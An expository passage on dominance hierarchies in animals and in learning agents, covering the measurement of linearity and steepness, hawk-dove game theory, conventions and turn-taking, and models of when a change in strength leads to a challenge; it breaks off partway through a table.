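# Dominance hierarchies among learning agents and whether they stay stable

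## What a dominance hierarchy is

A dominance hierarchy, or pecking order, is the network of relationships in a group that determines which members give way to which others. The idea comes from Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a Norwegian zoologist who started taking notes on chickens at about age ten and published his findings in 1922. According to *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022), he learned to tell the birds apart, recorded who pecked whom at feeding time, and found that he could rank them, from hens that pecked all the others to hens that were pecked by everyone.

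Strength did not fully explain the order. Schjelderup-Ebbe wrote that courage or luck in the moment often decided between two birds. According to *Universality out of order* (Holme, 2022), two hens settled which ranked higher when they first met, and only a rare incident changed this later. In an interview printed in *A Remembrance of Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe* (Price, 1995), Schjelderup-Ebbe's son recalled a childhood notebook on the subject and said that sickness could reverse the order between hens.

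That is a family memory, but two American zoologists later observed something similar. Masure and Allee (1934), in *The Social Order in Flocks of the Common Chicken and the Pigeon*, watched eleven young cockerels for 70 days. The second-ranking bird retreated from a fight after a hard peck in the eye, and the researchers moved him to another pen. They put him back two weeks later, when his eye had healed and he seemed to see normally, but he now ranked last. Even the bird that had been at the bottom, which nobody had yet seen peck another cockerel, pecked him. After five days he could no longer stand, and they took him out for good. Masure and Allee could not say whether the lost fight, the injury or the absence had caused his fall in rank.

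A dominance hierarchy reduces fighting for as long as its members keep to it. It is harder to say whether the hierarchy survives a change in their capabilities, meaning whatever raises a member's chance of winning a contest, such as strength, skill, foresight, or allies. The same question arises for artificial agents that learn by trial and error, because groups of them can form similar hierarchies without being told to.

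### Dominance belongs to a pair

Zoologists disagreed for decades about what "dominance" meant. In the mid-twentieth century, primate researchers often treated access to food or success in mating as signs of dominance. Strauss and colleagues recount that this became a problem when aggression, mating and feeding turned out to be only loosely related. In *The concept and definition of dominance in animal behaviour*, Drews (1993) reviewed the competing definitions. Some treated dominance as a property of an individual, and others as a property of encounters between two individuals.

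By Drews's definition, now the usual one, dominance is a pattern in the repeated contests of two individuals in which the same one wins consistently and the other shows "a default yielding response" and does not escalate. Contests include threats and retreats as well as fights. Yielding matters as much as winning, because an animal that beats its neighbour every time, but only after a hard fight, has not yet spared either of them the fighting. Masure and Allee's cockerels were a borderline case by this standard, since pairs with a fairly settled record still confronted each other and fought.

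"Dominant" and "subordinate" describe the two sides of one relationship, while rank describes a position in the whole network and can change even when every surviving relationship stays the same. Strauss and Shizuka (2022), in *The dynamics of dominance*, give the example of a top-ranking animal that dies, which moves everyone below it up one place even though nobody has beaten anybody. They call this passive mobility, and they call a reversal between two individuals active mobility.

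Dominance and rank describe an animal's relationships with others, not a trait of its character. In a flock of thirteen pullets (young hens) that Masure and Allee also watched, the sixth-ranking bird pecked seven others and yielded to five, so it was dominant or subordinate depending on which bird it faced. Strauss and Shizuka describe an experiment in which researchers enhanced the head plumage of golden-crowned sparrows, which signals high status. The change affected contests between strangers but not between familiar flockmates, who apparently relied on what they knew of each other.

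Several other kinds of influence superficially resemble dominance. Prestige is influence that people give freely, without threat, to someone with knowledge or skill. Leadership concerns where a group goes and who follows, and the animal that sets off first may not be the one that wins contests over food. Some animals have leverage, which Strauss and colleagues describe as control over something that others cannot take by force.

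In a chain of command, unlike a dominance hierarchy, somebody assigns the ranks and announces them with titles and badges. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, still regard the ranks of armies and companies as an extension of human dominance behaviour to groups too large for any one person to grasp. Designers can also impose an order on software. Rachum and colleagues mention work by Bakker and colleagues in which the experimenters set the graph of relationships between learning agents in advance, and cooperation rose. That result bears on whether an imposed order is useful, but it doesn't show whether agents would form an order themselves or keep one that no longer suited them.

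### Transitivity, linearity and steepness

In a group of four hens, A might dominate B, C and D, B might dominate C and D, and C might dominate D. This hierarchy is transitive because whenever one hen dominates a second and the second dominates a third, the first also dominates the third. Each of the six pairs also has a dominant hen, so the hierarchy is linear, and the hens rank in a single order from A to D.

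If C instead dominates A, the top three hens form a triangle in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. All three still dominate D. No ranking of A, B and C can be right, because each is dominated by one of the others. Schjelderup-Ebbe knew of such triangles from the start. Masure and Allee found one among their thirteen pullets, in eighth to tenth place, with the birds above it in a straight line and those below it in another. They found six triangles among their eleven cockerels.

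The usual measure of linearity is Landau's index. Count how many others each member dominates, and call that number v. For a group of n members, the index is

h = 12 / (n³ − n) × the sum of (v − (n − 1)/2)² over all members.

The index h runs from 0, when every member dominates the same number of others, to 1, when the hierarchy is a perfect line. The four hens in single file have v equal to 3, 2, 1 and 0, which gives h = 1. With the triangle, the values of v are 2, 2, 2 and 0, and h falls to 0.6.

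A small group can easily form a linear hierarchy by chance. If coin tosses settled all six pairs in a group of four, 24 of the 64 possible outcomes would be linear. For thirteen birds, the probability is about two in a hundred trillion, so something other than chance must have ordered the pullets. Strauss and colleagues report that hierarchies across many species are more transitive than expected by chance.

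Linearity depends only on which animal in each pair usually wins. In *Measuring and testing the steepness of dominance hierarchies*, de Vries, Stevens and Vervaecke (2006) proposed steepness as a measure of how reliably the dominant animal wins. They score each animal by adding up the shares of encounters it wins against each opponent, adding the same shares again weighted by how successful each opponent is, and subtracting the corresponding sums for losses. For a group of n animals, they rescale the scores to run from 0 to n − 1, plot them against rank and fit a straight line. Steepness is the absolute value of the line's slope.

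The table works this out for the four hens. The last two columns both refer to the single file without the triangle.

| Hen | Others she dominates, single file | Others she dominates, with the triangle | Score if the dominant always wins | Score if the dominant wins 60% of encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

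The steepness is 1 when the dominant animal in each pair always wins and 0.2 when it wins six times in ten, although both groups are perfectly linear. Real groups fall at various points between these values. *Aggressiveness predicts dominance rank in greylag geese* reports that in a flock of 111, the higher-ranking bird won about three quarters of encounters with birds up to ten places below it, and practically all encounters with birds 60 places below it. Dominance was much less settled among Masure and Allee's pigeons than among their hens. Two pigeons might swap roles within an hour, and 11 of the 21 pairs among seven females reversed at least once.

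These measures depend on how many encounters were observed. One win out of one encounter is weaker evidence than ten out of ten, so de Vries and colleagues count the first as 0.75 and the second as 0.95. For seven bonobos, this correction lowered steepness from 0.74 to 0.63. *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups* (Spicher, Huchard and Lukas, 2026) analyzes 156 sets of records from 38 primate species. Average linearity was 0.81 in both sexes, and average steepness was 0.84 for females and 0.81 for males. But steepness rose with the number of recorded encounters, and both measures fell when many pairs had no recorded encounter. A simulation can log every contest, so a simulated group may look more orderly than a troop of monkeys just because its records are more complete.

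### Winner and loser effects

If strength does not fully decide rank, something else must turn a few early contests into a lasting order. Winner and loser effects, which are found in many animals, are one candidate. An individual is more likely to win its next contest after a win, and more likely to lose it after a loss. This holds even against an opponent it has never met, so the effects are distinct from memory of a particular rival.

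Suppose A and B are equally strong and A beats B by luck. A then has a better chance of beating C than before, and B has a worse one. A second win for A widens the gap again. A may soon rank well above B even though they are equally strong. This is one way rank and capability can differ, so the top-ranked animal wouldn't necessarily win a contest between rested strangers.

The effects probably do not build a hierarchy alone. Strauss and colleagues judge that they may be too weak to produce the straight lines seen in many species. They name social context as another cause, meaning that animals also respond to contests between others in their group. Many animals also recognise their groupmates and remember how they fared against each one. In *Social order and egg production of hens*, van Dijkman, Groeneveld and colleagues report that small flocks soon settle into a straight line, while flocks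 of about 40 take longer and develop triangles. They attribute the delay to the difficulty of telling so many birds apart.

### Three kinds of instability

Schjelderup-Ebbe wrote that a hen who wins a contest becomes the despot "possibly forever but in any case for the time being". How long that lasts depends on what one counts as a change. Strauss and Shizuka found that researchers had used "instability" to mean three different things, and gave each a name.

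Membership instability is turnover in the group, as when D dies and a newcomer joins. Rank instability is a change in the order of existing members, as when B comes to dominate A. Aggression network instability is disorder in who attacks whom. For example, encounters between A and B that used to go one way now go either way, or new triangles appear in which A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A.

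One kind of change often leads to another. Male mandrills arrive in groups during the mating season, and the rank order among the males then becomes less stable. But each kind can also occur without the others. After the injured cockerel had fallen from second place to last and left the pen for good, Masure and Allee saw no change in the pecking among the remaining birds. Strauss and Shizuka cite close tracking of small groups of chickens, cichlid fish and mice. Pairs reversed in these groups, but the group tended to move from one transitive order to another, which Strauss and Shizuka call dynamic stability. Asking whether a hierarchy is stable therefore means asking at least two questions: whether particular individuals keep their places, and whether the group keeps some sort of order.

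How stable a hierarchy appears also depends on how often observers rank the animals. Monthly rankings can show at most 11 changes of position per animal in a year, while daily rankings can show up to 364, though many of the extra changes will be noise. Stability matters because Schjelderup-Ebbe thought that hierarchies exist to keep conflict in check. Strauss and Shizuka point out that this explanation becomes harder to defend if periods of instability do a group little harm.

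### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does, and training adjusts the policy so that actions with higher rewards become more frequent. A single agent in a fixed environment has a fixed problem to solve. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, so the problem changes as they learn. For example, two agents may claim the same item when a clash would lose each of them more reward than the item provides (the hawk-dove game of the next section). Pressing the claim is the better choice against an opponent that always gives way, but giving way is better against one that has learned to press. The best policy therefore depends on the opponent's,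 and an accident early in training may settle which agent ends up yielding.

Rachum and colleagues applied zoologists' terms to learning agents. Two agents are in a dominance relationship when one presses its claim against the other much more often than the reverse. Under this definition, evidence from both animals and software can help answer the same question, though each kind has its own limitations.

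Game theory can identify patterns of yielding that no individual gains by abandoning, given the payoffs, but it can't show that real animals or programs would ever reach them. Studies of animals involve real wounds and lost meals, but researchers can rarely change one animal's strength without changing something else, as the cockerel's case shows. They can do this more easily in simulations. In DomWorld, a model of primate groups, fixed rules decide whether an individual attacks or flees, while in a later model called SocDom the individuals learn from reward. Both models can show that a few rules are enough to produce a hierarchy, but not that monkeys follow those rules.

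Experiments with reinforcement learning allow more control. The experimenters set the rewards, record every contest and can restart the same group from scratch to see whether the same agent ranks highest again. The drawback is that the penalty for a "fight" is whatever number they chose. Groups of language-model agents have a different problem. These models have learned from human writing, which is full of bosses, experts and people who defer to them, so a hierarchy among them may come more from that writing than from anything the agents have learned about one another.

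## When yielding to a rival is the best reply

A subordinate animal repeatedly gives way to the same rival, losing a meal or a mate each time. Game theory can explain why yielding may still be its best choice, even if it is just as strong as its rival.

### The hawk-dove game

John Maynard Smith and George Price argued in a 1973 paper that an animal can itself benefit from holding back in a fight. Many zoologists at the time followed Konrad Lorenz in thinking that animals hold back because all-out fighting would endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price compared five fixed strategies in a computer simulation and favoured the "retaliator", which displays harmlessly but fights back if attacked. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) links this strategy to Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard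 Smith, 1974) extended the argument to displays, which are contests without physical contact won by whichever animal carries on longer.

The hawk-dove game appears in its simple form in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976). People often credit it to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara point out that this is not strictly correct. Economists call the game Chicken, and Rachum and colleagues built their experiments with learning agents on the same idea.

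Two animals want a resource worth V. Each plays either hawk, fighting for the resource if necessary, or dove, giving way to a hawk. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource. Two doves settle without fighting, and each gets the resource half the time. Two hawks fight until one is injured, and then the winner gains V and the loser loses C. Equal rivals each win half their fights, so a fight is worth (V − C)/2 to each on average.

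With V = 4 and C = 6, an animal can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival plays hawk | Rival plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Play hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Play dove | 0 | 2 |

The best reply, the move that earns the most given what the rival does, is always the opposite of the rival's move. Pressing against a dove earns 4 rather than the 2 from yielding, and yielding to a hawk earns 0 rather than the −1 from pressing.

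Yielding to a rival that will fight is the best reply only if the harm from injury, C, is larger than the value of the resource, V. If V is larger, a fight has a positive expected payoff, and hawk is the best reply whatever the rival does. Leimar and McNamara give the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, of whom at most one can inherit the colony. A queen that yields has no later chance to reproduce, so the queens fight to the death.

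Now suppose nothing distinguishes the two animals, so neither can tell which should yield. If the rival plays hawk with probability p, playing hawk earns 4 − 5p on average and playing dove earns 2 − 2p. The two are equal at p = 2/3. Yielding is the better reply when rivals play hawk more often than that, and playing hawk is better when they do so less often. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the balance lies at V/C in general and is evolutionarily stable, which means that once a whole population behaves this way, no rare alternative can do better. Each animal might play hawk two thirds of the time, or two thirds of the population might always play hawk and the rest always dove.

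At this balance, known as the mixed equilibrium, both animals play hawk, and so fight, in 4/9 (44%) of meetings. Losing a fight lowers an animal's payoff by 6, so fights reduce the pair's combined payoff from 4 to an average of 1.33 per meeting, or 0.67 for each animal.

### What a fixed order saves, and who pays for it

Suppose instead that A always plays hawk against B, and B always plays dove, so they never fight. A earns 4 at every meeting and B earns 0. The mean is 2, three times what it was without the order, but B is worse off, since it used to average 0.67. A gains everything saved by not fighting, plus the 0.67 that B lost.

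B still yields because A plays hawk, and against a hawk B gets 0 for yielding and −1 for fighting. B would get 0.67 in the mixed equilibrium, but A would have to return to it too, and A has no reason to give up its payoff of 4. Neither animal can gain by changing only its own behaviour, so the order is a Nash equilibrium. It is therefore stable, even though it benefits only A.

The size of the saving depends on the cost of losing a fight. The figures below vary only that cost and keep V at 4.

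| Cost of losing a fight | Meetings that are fights, without an order | What each animal earns without an order | What an order saves the pair per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| 6 | 44% | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 12 | 11% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 40 | 1% | 1.80 | 0.40 |

When losing a fight does far more harm than the resource is worth, equal rivals seldom fight even without a dominance order, so an order prevents few injuries. It mostly moves the resource from one animal to the other, and the subordinate gives up almost half of V at every meeting. When losing does only slightly more harm than the resource is worth, a pair without an order wastes most of V on fighting, and the subordinate gives up very little by accepting one. A low rate of fighting in an orderly group is therefore weak evidence that the order prevents much harm, because the same animals might have fought just as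 rarely without it.

The argument so far treats each meeting separately, but real rivals meet many times, and B might fight now in the hope that A will eventually back down. Over ten fights, B would lose ten points on average compared with yielding, and would more than recover them in three meetings as the dominant. But holding out makes sense only if A will give in, and A can reason about B in the same way. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) notes that when players care enough about future meetings, a very large class of strategies can form an equilibrium. Repetition makes other arrangements possible but does not by itself determine which one a pair will reach.

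### Conventions unrelated to strength

Maynard Smith and Parker considered contests in which the two animals differ in some way that both can see, such as which found the resource first. They assumed that being first makes an animal neither stronger nor more eager to win. Even so, the rule "press if you were first, yield if you were second" is evolutionarily stable when C exceeds V. The owner, which was first, does best to press because the intruder will yield, and the intruder does best to yield because the owner will press. The opposite rule, under which owners yield to intruders, is stable for the same reason.

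Such a rule can also displace the mixed equilibrium. In a population that plays hawk two thirds of the time, a rare animal that follows the ownership rule earns 0.67, the same as everyone else. When two followers meet, each earns 2 on average, because each is the owner half the time. An animal that ignores the rule averages only 1.33 against a follower, so the rule spreads as soon as its followers start to meet one another.

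Every animal gains from the ownership rule, because one that yields as an intruder today will be an owner another day. A subordinate in a dominance relationship can't expect to trade roles with the same rival. Maynard Smith and Parker left dominance hierarchies out of the evidence for their theory, reasoning that an animal's behaviour there probably depends on its earlier meetings with the same opponent.

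Two experiments examined how ownership affects contests between animals. Male swallowtail butterflies in California occupy hilltops, where females come to mate, and a newcomer usually retreats from the resident without a long contest. A biologist named Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark on the other's day. After two weeks he released both together, and they fought a long and physically damaging contest. In the other experiment, Hans Kummer put a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes, then let in a second male who had been watching. The second male left the pair alone. When Kummer repeated the test with another female and swapped the males' roles, the male who was with her first again kept her.

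The baboon result is more convincing than the butterfly result because the same two males each won once, so a difference in strength cannot explain both outcomes. The butterflies may have fought because each took itself to be the owner, but two weeks on a good hilltop could also have made each keener to keep it.

Later research on another butterfly, the speckled wood, counts against a pure convention. In an early field experiment, a researcher netted the owner of a patch of sunlight and released it once another male had moved in, and the new owner won every time. Leimar and McNamara report that later work did not confirm this. Owners that left for a while typically came back and retook their patch after an aerial contest, and males that had recently met females near a patch persisted for longer. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually win because they are stronger or value the place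 more. An arbitrary rule would be enough to settle contests in theory, but there is much less evidence that animals rely on one.

Two rules may still be stable if the animals differ in strength. Maynard Smith and Parker called it "paradoxical" when the weaker animal, or the one with less to gain, gets the resource. With V = 4 and C = 6, a rule that the larger animal yields is stable as long as the larger one would win fewer than 60% of fights, because it would then lose more than it gained, on average, by fighting a rival that will not back down.

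Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that this happens in nature, because the common-sense rule is always available in the same circumstances and a population is more likely to reach it. They showed that when one side has more to gain from a contest, a population that starts out ignoring the difference can evolve the common-sense rule but not the paradoxical one. Their argument is about how rules evolve over generations, so it does not rule out two particular animals settling into the wrong order through chance events in their first meetings.

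### Correlated equilibrium

The economist Robert Aumann described the general form of such arrangements in the 1970s and called it a correlated equilibrium. Imagine a device that picks a pair of moves at random, with probabilities both players know, and tells each player only its own move. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying, given that the other obeys. Written out, for every move a that the device might recommend to a player, and every alternative a′,

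the sum over b of P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ the sum over b of P(b | a) × u(a′, b),

where b is the other player's move, P(b | a) is the probability that the other player was told b, and u is the first player's payoff.

In the hawk-dove game, a shared signal can settle who yields, as a traffic light does at a crossing. Suppose the signal recommends "A hawk, B dove" with probability q and "A dove, B hawk" otherwise. A player told to play hawk knows that the other will yield, so it earns 4 by obeying and 2 by disobeying. A player told to play dove knows that the other will play hawk, so it earns 0 by obeying and −1 by disobeying. Both players therefore obey for any value of q and never fight. On average, A earns 4q and B earns 4(1 − q).

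A fixed dominance relationship is the case where q is 1. A fair coin, or an ownership rule under which each animal comes first half the time, makes q 1/2 and gives each animal 2. The mixed equilibrium is also a special case, in which the two recommendations are independent, so both animals sometimes fight. All the arrangements without fights save the same amount and differ only in how they divide it. Avoiding injury therefore can't explain why a pair ends up with an unequal division, since an equal one would have been just as safe.

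Animals have no device to instruct them, so they must rely on a signal that both can observe and interpret the same way. Maynard Smith and Parker noted that a poor predictor of who would win can still settle contests if both sides perceive it accurately. If they sometimes misread it, both may believe they are entitled to press their claim, and they fight. Evolution need not fix the signal in advance. *Tragedy of the commune* describes hawk-dove players that learn to attach meanings to arbitrary signals and, under certain conditions, outperform both pure hawks and pure doves.

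### Past results as the signal

Two equally matched animals that have met before can use the result of their last conflict to settle the next one. Van Doorn, Hengeveld and Weissing (2003), in *The evolution of social dominance I*, studied whether this signal is enough for dominance to evolve. All individuals in their model had the same fighting ability, so an earlier win carried no information about who would win the next fight. Several evolutionarily stable strategies emerged, and all of them avoided fights by using the only difference between rivals, the outcome of their previous conflicts. In some, the previous winner pressed and the previous loser yielded, which produced lasting dominance between equals. In others, the previous loser pressed and the previous winner yielded.

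Equal animals might come to follow the first of these conventions, although it leaves one of them with nothing, because each can expect to gain more with it than without it. If two animals meet ten times, with V = 4 and C = 6, and the winner of the first meeting gets the resource at all the others, then winning the first meeting is worth 40 rather than 4. That is far more than the cost of an injury, so both animals fight. Each has an even chance of winning and can expect (40 − 6)/2 = 17 over the ten meetings, compared with 6.7 without any convention.

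Before they know who will win the first fight, both agents therefore do better on average with the convention. The winner ends with a total of 40 and the loser with −6. At each meeting after the fight, the loser faces the familiar choice between 0 and −1. This also implies that a lasting order makes the first contest more violent, because so much depends on the result.

Kura, Broom and Kandler (2016), in *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*, found a similar shift from early fighting to peace. Their individuals also start out identical, but winning multiplies an individual's fighting ability and losing reduces it. If a win added 10% and a loss took away 10%, the winner of a first fight would have a 55% chance of winning a rematch. An individual fights only if the ratio of its ability to its opponent's reaches its threshold for aggression. In each scenario,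 a single best threshold evolved. With that threshold, the hierarchy formed quickly, and after that there were no more fights in which both sides were aggressive.

The loser yields for different reasons in the two models. In the model of Kura and colleagues, it has become less likely to win, whereas in van Doorn and colleagues' model it is as likely to win as ever and yields only because its rival will press for the resource. An observer could not tell these cases apart just by seeing which animal yielded. The difference would show if the winner stopped pressing, because the loser in van Doorn and colleagues' model could then take over the resource at no disadvantage.

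### Sharing and taking turns

Two rivals could also avoid fighting by both playing dove at every meeting and sharing the resource. Each would earn 2, but either would be tempted to play hawk against the other's dove and take 4. Hall and colleagues tested how well sharing holds up when the same two animals meet repeatedly, using tournaments of 1,000 rounds between pairs of strategies. Seven strategies used the exact chance of winning a fight. Nine ignored it, including "tit for tat", which starts with dove and then copies the opponent's last move. Sharing was stable only when fights did little harm and the animals were similar in strength. Dominance was stable under most other conditions.

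The payoffs suggest that this happens because sharing depends on a believable threat to fight back, and the threat isn't believable when fights are too dangerous. Hall and colleagues subtract a tenth of the resource's value from the winner's payoff and 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2 times that value from the loser's. With the smallest penalty for losing, an equally matched rival that fights back against a hawk still expects to gain 35% of the resource's value, so its threat is believable. With the largest, it expects to lose 15% and would do better to yield.

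In another set of simulations, Hall and colleagues gave the animals no advance knowledge of who was stronger. Animals using the most successful strategies fought for a limited period to find out, then settled into a stable relationship without fights. But none of the sixteen strategies in the earlier tournaments was designed to take turns, so those tournaments did not test dominance against turn-taking, its closest alternative.

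Turn-taking means that A presses and B yields at one meeting, and they swap roles at the next. The reverse convention in van Doorn and colleagues' model amounts to turn-taking if only the latest meeting counts, since a loser that presses becomes the winner and must yield next time. Unlike sharing, turn-taking needs no threat of later punishment between two animals that keep to it, because at each meeting one plays hawk and the other plays dove, and each move is a best reply to the other. With V = 4, each animal averages 2, so the total is the same as under dominance but divided equally.

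Turn-taking also removes most of the reason to fight at the start. Over ten meetings, each animal gets the resource five times, no matter who goes first. Each earns 20 if they start peacefully, compared with an expected 17 each if two equally matched animals first fight over permanent rank.

Franz, van der Post and colleagues (2011), in *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, simulated how stable dominance and turn-taking might evolve over 5,000 generations. They placed individuals of differing strength in groups of ten, where every pair met ten times per generation. Each individual kept a separate probability of pressing its claim against each groupmate. An inherited number determined how this probability changed after a win or a loss. If the number was positive, winners became more likely to press and losers less likely, which led to stable dominance. If it was strongly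 negative, the effect reversed and pairs took turns. A second inherited number set how much evidence of being weaker an individual needed before it gave up a fight.

Turn-taking therefore needed no more memory than dominance in this model. An individual had to recognise its partner and react to how their last conflict had ended. The simulated animals also signalled whether they were willing to fight, but Franz and colleagues say this assumption was not essential. Outside the model, dominance can probably work with less memory. An animal can yield because of a loser effect or a visible badge of status without remembering its rival, but it could not use either to work out whose turn it was with a particular partner.

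Turn-taking evolved only when the resource was worth little, up to a value of 4 on a scale where each round of fighting reduced an evenly matched animal's payoff by 1. Even then, populations could settle on dominance instead. Among themselves, turn-takers did better than individuals that competed for dominance, because their few fights were very short. But a turn-taker paired with a dominance-seeker kept trying to claim its turn, and the rival's refusal to yield led to repeated, damaging fights. The dominance-seeker was more persistent and got the resource more often. More valuable resources favoured still more persistence, until turn-taking could no longer survive. At a value of 4, turn-takers did better than dominance-seekers only if they made up nearly the whole group.

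Franz and colleagues also found that turn-taking evolved over a wider range of resource values when individuals judged relative strength less accurately, met fewer times or lived in larger groups. All of these make it harder to find out who is stronger. An earlier model by Crowley also favoured turn-taking when rivals could not assess each other and fights were not very harmful. In Franz and colleagues' model, however, turn-taking could evolve even though individuals could judge their opponents well by fighting for longer.

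Animals can learn to take turns in the laboratory. Leimar and McNamara mention pairs of rats in which one sat on a platform so that the other could feed without getting a shock, and then they swapped. Franz and colleagues knew of no study that had found, or even looked for, turn-taking over contested resources in the wild. Researchers could easily have missed it, because a pair that alternates perfectly has an even record of wins and so looks like a pair with no settled relationship. A group of such pairs has a steepness of zero. The order of the wins would reveal the difference. We can't tell from counts of wins and losses whether the frequent reversals among Masure and Allee's pigeons were turn-taking or fighting without a settled result.

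## When a change in strength makes a challenge worthwhile

The rivals in the previous section were mostly equal in strength and stayed that way. In real groups, subordinates grow, heal and find allies, while dominants age. A hierarchy can survive some of these changes, because a subordinate that has become slightly stronger may still do best to yield.

### The challenge threshold

Suppose A dominates B and always fights for the resource, and B would win a fight with probability p. The winner gains V and the loser loses C, as in the hawk-dove game. Fighting is then worth pV − (1 − p)C to B, and yielding is worth 0. B does better to fight when

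p > C/(V + C).

With V = 4 and C = 6, the threshold is 0.6, the same limit as for the rule that the larger animal yields.

The same calculation applies to A. If B always fought, A would yield unless its own chance of winning exceeded 0.6, that is, unless p were below 0.4.

| B's chance of winning a fight | Orders that sustain themselves |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | A dominant |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Either |
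| Above 0.6 | B dominant |

In the middle range, rank depends on history. If B grows steadily stronger, it takes over when its chance of winning passes 0.6. If it then weakens, A regains its place only when B's chance falls below 0.4. More dangerous fights widen this range. With C = 16 it runs from 0.2 to 0.8, so an animal that would win three fights in four may go on yielding. Kura and colleagues set an animal's chance of winning equal to its share of the pair's combined fighting ability. Under that rule, a challenger must be more than C/V times as strong as the dominant for a challenge to be worthwhile, or 1.5 times when C is 6 and four times when C is 16.

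The threshold assumes that A will always fight. In the middle range, A would also be worse off fighting a determined challenger, so the order there depends on B expecting A not to back down.

The threshold also assumes that a win gives B the resource only once, and that A then presses its claim again. If one win permanently reversed the ranks, B would get the resource at every remaining meeting for the risk of a single injury. With ten meetings left, the threshold would fall from 0.6 to 6/46, or about 0.13. A dominant agent that keeps pressing its claim after a defeat is therefore much harder to replace than one that gives up its rank after one loss.

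### Uncertainty about who would win

B may not know its chance of winning, p. Suppose p is either 0.3 or 0.8, and B thinks both values are equally likely. The average is 0.55, so B should yield if it can fight only once.

If B can fight again, the first fight is also a test. On average, that fight leaves B worse off by 0.5. If B loses, it lowers its estimate of its chance of winning to 0.41 and goes back to yielding. If B wins, it raises the estimate to 0.66, which makes another fight worth 0.64. Since B wins the first fight 55% of the time, each later meeting adds about 0.35 to the value of the test, so two later meetings are enough to make up for the average loss. Uncertainty can therefore lead to challenges that a subordinate who knew only its average chance would never make. It can also preserve an outdated order if B has too few meetings left to make a test worthwhile.

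The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both could avoid the losses of war by settling. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that it cannot credibly share. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, so their estimates of victory added up to well over 100%. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Fearon notes that a rising state may seek a fight to show that it is stronger than others realise. A subordinate that has grown stronger may have the same reason to fight.

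### Talent, past wins and the rank advantage

In the threshold calculation, a subordinate yields to avoid the harm of fighting. Winner and loser effects can also keep a stronger animal in a lower rank, even if fights are harmless. *Talent and experience shape competitive social hierarchies* (Pósfai and D'Souza, 2018) models how these effects combine with differences in ability.

They started from an older model by Bonabeau and colleagues that ignores ability. Every member of a group begins with a score of zero. At each step, the model pairs members at random. The member with the higher score is more likely to win, and the winner's score rises by an amount δ. All scores then shrink by a fraction µ, so old wins gradually stop counting, and if µ is large, a small lead can disappear before it grows.

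Pósfai and D'Souza gave each member a fixed talent, b, which stands for strength, intelligence or anything else that helps to win a contest and does not depend on past results. If x is a member's score, the chance that i beats j is

1 / (1 + exp(−β[(xᵢ + bᵢ) − (xⱼ + bⱼ)])),

where β sets how reliably the higher total wins. For a pair, the outcome depends on the difference in talent and on ε = µ/(δβ), which measures forgetting relative to the effect of a win. The table solves their equation for a talent difference that would let the better animal win 73% of contests if neither had any history.

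| Forgetting relative to the effect of a win (ε) | Who can be dominant | Contests the dominant wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The more talented | 84% |
| 0.2 | The more talented | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | The less talented | 98% |

Pósfai and D'Souza describe this as a trade-off between stability and fairness. When forgetting is fast, the more talented animal always becomes dominant, but the subordinate still wins about one contest in six. When wins count for more, the relationship is much more stable, but the less talented animal may be dominant. In the last row, an animal that would win only 27% of contests between strangers wins almost all of them because it has won before. A larger difference in talent makes this less likely, since wins must then count for more to keep the less talented animal dominant.

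For larger groups, they considered the limit in which the higher total always wins. In a settled group of N members, the animal ranked kth beats the N − k animals below it. Its score levels off where the gains from these wins balance forgetting, at (N − k)δ/(µ(N − 1)). Each step up the hierarchy is therefore worth

Δx = δ/(µ(N − 1)).

An animal can pass the one directly above it only if its talent exceeds that animal's by more than Δx, the rank advantage. Stronger winner effects raise the rank advantage, and faster forgetting lowers it.

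Pósfai and D'Souza then repeatedly removed a random member, added a newcomer at the bottom and waited for the ranks to settle. With a very small rank advantage, the most talented rose to the top. With a very large one, members advanced only when someone above them left, so rank followed seniority. For 100 members with normally distributed talent, talent and seniority affected rank equally when the rank advantage was about 0.36 standard deviations of talent.

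Near that point, higher-ranked animals are more talented on average, yet an animal's immediate superior is more likely than not to be less talented than it is. This happens because a pair in the wrong order is hard to break up. Any newcomer good enough to pass the more talented animal below can also pass the less talented one above, so no newcomer settles between them. In their paper's supplement, Pósfai and D'Souza show that as many as 69% of neighbouring pairs can be in the wrong order in very large groups.

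There is little evidence from animals so far. Pósfai and D'Souza cite an experiment by Tung and colleagues, who formed groups of macaques by introducing the animals one at a time and found a correlation of 0.61 between rank and time in the group. That fits a hierarchy in which seniority matters a good deal but does not fully determine rank. The experiment does not test the predictions about talent, which is much harder to measure.

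### When one departure lets others rise

The rank advantage has a surprising effect when a member leaves. Suppose the rank advantage is 0.36, and three neighbours in a large group have talents of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 from the top down, the reverse of the correct order. The table shows their scores relative to that of the lowest of the three.

| Position | Talent | Total with all three present | Total after the middle animal leaves |
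|---|---|---|---|
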